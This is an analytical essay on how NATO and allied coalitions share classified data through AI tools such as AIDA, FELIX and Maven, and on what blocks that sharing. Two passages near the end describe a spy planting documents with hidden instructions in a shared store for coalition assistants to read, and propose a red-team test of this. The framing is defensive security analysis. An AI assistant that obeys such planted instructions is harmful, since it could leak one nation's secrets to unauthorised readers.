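NATO's assistant, AIDA, is an example of a shared enclave. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a chatbot on NATO's classified network that uses RAG to search hundreds of thousands of files at different classification levels and cites its sources. The command, which develops the alliance's future capabilities, plans to add document drafting and teams of agents. NATO does not appear to have published how many people use AIDA, how often its answers are right, or whether it has ever shown users files above their clearance.

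A related tool, AI FELIX, reads incoming documents, tags them with details such as author, subject and classification, and forwards them to the right office. The command says it has cut processing time by 80% and expects it to serve more than 20,000 users. FELIX has also tagged NATO's entire archive. The command considers it better than people at tagging, but gives no error rate. AIDA may rely on these tags when it searches. If it does, a file that FELIX misclassifies could be shown to someone who isn't cleared to read it.

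In November 2025 NATO's communications agency bought an air-gapped version of Google's cloud for JATEC, the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre in Poland. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Testing NATO Tech*, the alliance is moving all its networks to cloud technology, and JATEC will be the first place to combine a classified cloud with AI tools. JATEC is a demanding place to start because NATO runs it jointly with Ukraine, which is not a member, so the cloud's labels have to give colleagues in the same building different access to data. User numbers and results seem to be unpublished.

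### NATO's version of Maven

NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir in 2025. A NATO representative told Janes (2025) that the purchase was one of the fastest in the alliance's history, taking six months, and that the software was already in use in nine member nations.

Maven reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026), which is based on a NATO press release. *Melting the frozen middle*, published by Forces News on 30 November, mentions only initial capability "earlier this year", which was probably an earlier milestone. It also says that all 32 nations have access and that everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, can use the system. NATO plans to extend it to the rest of the organisation. The number of actual users doesn't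 appear to be public.

NATO's Maven Smart System has full accreditation for the alliance's classified network, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*. The centre used Maven in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026 to automate parts of the script and the simulated enemy's responses. The exercise was a useful test of the software, but it doesn't show whether Maven keeps one nation's secrets from another. Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs the project, told a conference that NATO now had the alliance's most advanced platform for managing identity-based access and need-to-know, according to AFCEA, a defence electronics association. He said his team had connected 15 other systems to it in under a year. David is describing his own programme, and NATO has published no test of those controls that an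 outsider could check.

The Joint Warfare Centre also notes that NATO's Maven can run any AI model, including those from France's Mistral and America's Meta. A European government worried about losing access to an American model could therefore switch to a French one inside the same system, though it would still depend on Palantir for the system itself.

### The November exercise

*AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) reports that more than 250 people from over 40 countries took part in the Crossed Swords exercise in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November 2026. NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training institution in Estonia, organised it. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) says the exercise combined offensive cyber operations with conventional ones. According to Fox and Lion, participants used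 OpenAI's Daybreak programme to build, deploy and evaluate their own AI agents, with an emphasis on human oversight.

Tucker calls the participants NATO operators, but NATO has only 32 members, so some of the countries must have been partners. Exercises like this one are therefore a good way to test agents that serve people with different access rights. The agents' success rates, their mistakes and the classification of the data do not appear to be public. *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025), a set of slides by the directors of the previous year's exercise, is marked unclassified and gives similar numbers, about 240 people from 40 nations. If the 2026 exercise also used unclassified material, it tested whether a mixed group can build agents quickly, but not whether those agents protect national secrets.

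### Trials among closer allies

The United States uses the term "mission partner environment" for a network it shares with allies. It has run many trials on such networks, but few have led to published results on labelled data.

Executive Gov's *US, Allies Test AI-Enabled Human-Machine Teaming in Coalition Battle Management Sprint* describes DASH 3, a recent trial at a US Air Force centre in Las Vegas. Allied operators worked with AI that supports battle management decisions, and the organisers studied how much people trusted it. The experiment did not test whether the software would withhold American secrets from allied operators.

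AUKUS, the partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, has gone further in sharing AI models than in sharing documents. In April 2023 the three countries flew a joint swarm of drones over an English training area to find and track military vehicles. The countries exchanged AI models and retrained them while the drones were in the air. Later that year their defence ministers announced common algorithms for the three countries' P-8A patrol aircraft, to process data from each nation's sonobuoys, which are floating microphones used to detect submarines.

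Those algorithms would let an Australian crew benefit from American submarine data without reading the American reports, much as an answer-only interface would. The three governments have not published error rates for them or said publicly who may use a model trained on all three nations' secrets. No US, Five Eyes or AUKUS trial appears to have publicly reported how often labelled data reached the wrong country, which is the figure a disclosure officer would most want to see before trusting such a system.

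### Four uses of AI in a coalition

*Coalition Operations*, by Emelia Probasco, Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn, is the most direct study of the obstacles coalitions face. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published it in September 2026. It examines four uses of AI, mostly with Maven as the example, and concludes that the main obstacles are political or bureaucratic.

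The four uses face different obstacles. Translation is the closest to a purely technical problem. Misunderstandings between allies have contributed to near-fatal incidents, and real-time translation software helps without any change to release rules.

A common operating picture, the shared map of where everyone is, needs connected networks and agreed data formats as well as permission to share. Joint targeting also has to respect national caveats, the limits each government sets on what its forces may do. Staffs have tracked these in what CSET calls "enormous spreadsheets". Software can track caveats better than a spreadsheet can, but each government still decides whether to lift its own.

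The study's remaining case is foreign disclosure, the process by which officials decide what an ally may see. The obstacle is bureaucratic if an American official would gladly release a satellite picture but needs two days to find the right rule, and AI can shorten that search. If Washington doesn't want Germany to have the picture, the obstacle is political, and AI would only speed up the refusal.

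NATO's experience supports the part of the finding about bureaucracy. CSET reports that accreditation can take 18 months on US networks, while NATO's Maven got initial approval in six months and full approval in a year. The software is much the same, so most of the difference probably comes from how NATO and the US make decisions. The comparison is rough, because the 18 months is not an average and the US versions run on more networks, but the gap still suggests that technology is not the main obstacle.

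Some officers' reluctance to use Maven may be another obstacle. David told Forces News that NATO's admirals and generals support it, but that many of his peers in the middle ranks would rather stick with PowerPoint. Training might change that, but a treaty or a better model would not.

### Lynch and Vandier want new rules

Two senior NATO officers also attribute the problem to the rules. One of them, Major General Paul Lynch, is a British Royal Marine in charge of NATO intelligence policy. He told a conference in Colorado in May 2026 that the way to an AI advantage "runs primarily through governance", according to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*. He said commercial satellite data now enters NATO mostly through exceptions and workarounds, and has to cross 32 national classification systems. He called for new policies on data use,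 classification guides, contracts and releasability rules.

Lynch gave an example in which two nations' models, each trained on its own images and labels, send a commander contradictory reports. Better sharing permissions would make such conflicts more common. To choose between the reports, the commander would need to know how each nation trained its model and the confidence level of each result. Lynch expects the next three years to determine whether NATO agrees on standards for providing this information before the technology advances beyond them.

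Accounts of his speech differ. Military Times reports that he wanted one common AI model for the whole alliance, while Breaking Defense quotes him asking for "common AI model documentation" and common interfaces. The direct quotation is better evidence, and it is a much smaller request, because each nation could keep its own model as long as it described the model in the same way as everyone else.

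Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads Allied Command Transformation, made a similar complaint in November 2026, according to Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026). He reportedly blamed outdated security policies that limit allies' ability to share classified information. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in NATO's failings, and it took his remarks from another publication, Rapporteur, so his exact words are uncertain. But the complaint fits what Lynch said in public. Vandier also told Rapporteur that AI could help the members' military systems work together.

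In a 2025 study for NATO's air command, the alliance's lessons-learned centre, JALLC, found an obstacle to sharing that new classification guides wouldn't remove. It examined concerns about exchanging intelligence and targeting data, and about getting nations to provide the right information on their own capabilities and plans. A government may have good reasons to keep such plans from its allies, and a common classification label wouldn't change those reasons. The full study is open only to people with a suitable clearance.

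### What makes a cloud sovereign

Even allies who agree to share data may disagree about whose computers should hold it. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* (2026) argues that a lack of sensors isn't NATO's core challenge on its eastern flank, and examines how cloud computing could combine the data allies already collect. But governments are divided over what counts as a sovereign cloud.

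Some countries only require the servers to be on their territory. Others also want their own staff to run the servers, with no connection to the supplier. Germany's armed forces chose this arrangement in 2025, when their IT company ordered an air-gapped Google cloud for its own data centres. France's strictest civilian standard, SecNumCloud, goes further and limits foreign ownership of the provider. One reason is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when they store it abroad.

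Demands for an air gap and for a supplier outside American control address different concerns. An air gap makes it very hard for Google to read the data or hand it over, even if an American court orders it to. Only a supplier outside American control can also promise future updates.

Allies have grown more suspicious of American suppliers. The German Marshall Fund (2026) reports that many European governments are reacting to volatile US foreign policy by reasserting sovereignty over defence technology. According to CSET, allies face a political backlash over deals with companies such as Palantir, and DoD's treatment of Anthropic has deepened their suspicion. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, concludes that European allies must be able to use advanced military AI without the United States and should build an entire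 AI industry of their own.

CSET worries that sovereign AI will complicate future operations, and it could if France and Germany each built a closed system. Coalition members need to accept one another's logins, labels and interfaces, but they don't all need to use the same cloud. A French-owned cloud can support this as well as an American one. Vandier discussed how to combine national technology with interoperability in a September podcast, *Collective Defense in an Era of Tokens and Data Links* (Vandier and Field, 2026). The risk is that governments will fund the clouds first and put off connecting them.

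### One weak member

Security officers have serious reasons to defend rules that look outdated to an admiral. A secret shared with 32 nations is only as safe as the most careless of them, and the rules may exist because somebody once betrayed the alliance. Herman Simm, who had been in charge of security at Estonia's defence ministry and was supposed to enforce the rules, passed NATO secrets to Russia for years before his arrest in 2008.

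If a coalition shares an AI system, a spy in one country's ministry could also plant a document with hidden instructions in the shared data store, and every nation's assistant might read it.

The argument has limits. Suppose 31 members each have a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, and a 32nd, with a badly run ministry, has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one breach in the alliance is 41%. Excluding the 32nd member cuts it to 27%, so most of the risk remains. The weak member is also not always a small one. In 2022 and 2023 Jack Teixeira, an American airman, posted US secrets in an online chat group, including some about allied forces in Ukraine.

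How much one breach exposes also depends on the design. If every user can read everything in a shared archive, one stolen login exposes all of it. If the software checks each report's label against the user's country, an intruder with an Estonian login can read only what Estonian users may see. The security officers' argument is therefore stronger against an archive open to all users than against one with precise labels. But this protection depends on the labels working, so the officers have reason to demand proof that they do, and NATO hasn't published any.

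### An exercise that would settle it

CWIX, NATO's annual interoperability event, is a suitable place for the test. The 2026 event ran from 8 to 26 June and was the largest so far, according to NATO Joint Force Training Centre's *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* (2026). More than 4,000 participants from 46 allied and partner nations connected their systems and fixed what failed (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2026). The scale of the event is evidence that the technical problems are real. In 2025 NATO demonstrated Maven there but left it out of the official tests "for technical reasons", an official told Janes.

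The organisers could give four mixed groups of officers the same 200 requests for information, such as the one about the bridges. Two groups would use today's separate networks, and two would use a shared AI system that accepts national logins and labels. In each pair, one group would follow today's release rules and the other would follow rules the nations had agreed in advance. The table shows invented results for the typical time taken to answer a request.

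| | Today's release rules | Rules agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 10 hours | 3 hours |
| Shared AI system | 8 hours | 10 minutes |

With these results, new rules alone would save seven hours and new technology alone only two, so Lynch and CSET would be right that rules should come first. Saving the last three hours would require both. If the figures for technology and rules were reversed, NATO should buy equipment before it rewrites any policies.

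The trial should measure accuracy as well as speed, because the quickest way to answer 200 requests is to release everything. Disclosure officers from each nation should decide beforehand who may see what, and the organisers should count both wrong releases and wrong refusals. They should also give a team of attackers one nation's login service, including its signing key, and let them plant documents in the shared store. If the attackers obtained only what that nation could already read, and no other nation's assistant obeyed the planted documents, there would be much less reason to fear that one weak member exposes all the others. If they reached every nation's reports, the coalition should keep the old rules until the system is fixed.

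Using invented intelligence reports would let NATO publish the results, but officials would release them more readily than real ones, because sharing a fake satellite picture does no harm. The organisers should therefore repeat a small part of the exercise with real reports and the officials who normally decide on them. If those officials took ten minutes to decide on the invented reports and two days on real ones with the same markings, the delay would come from a reluctance to share, which clearer rules and better software would not remove.
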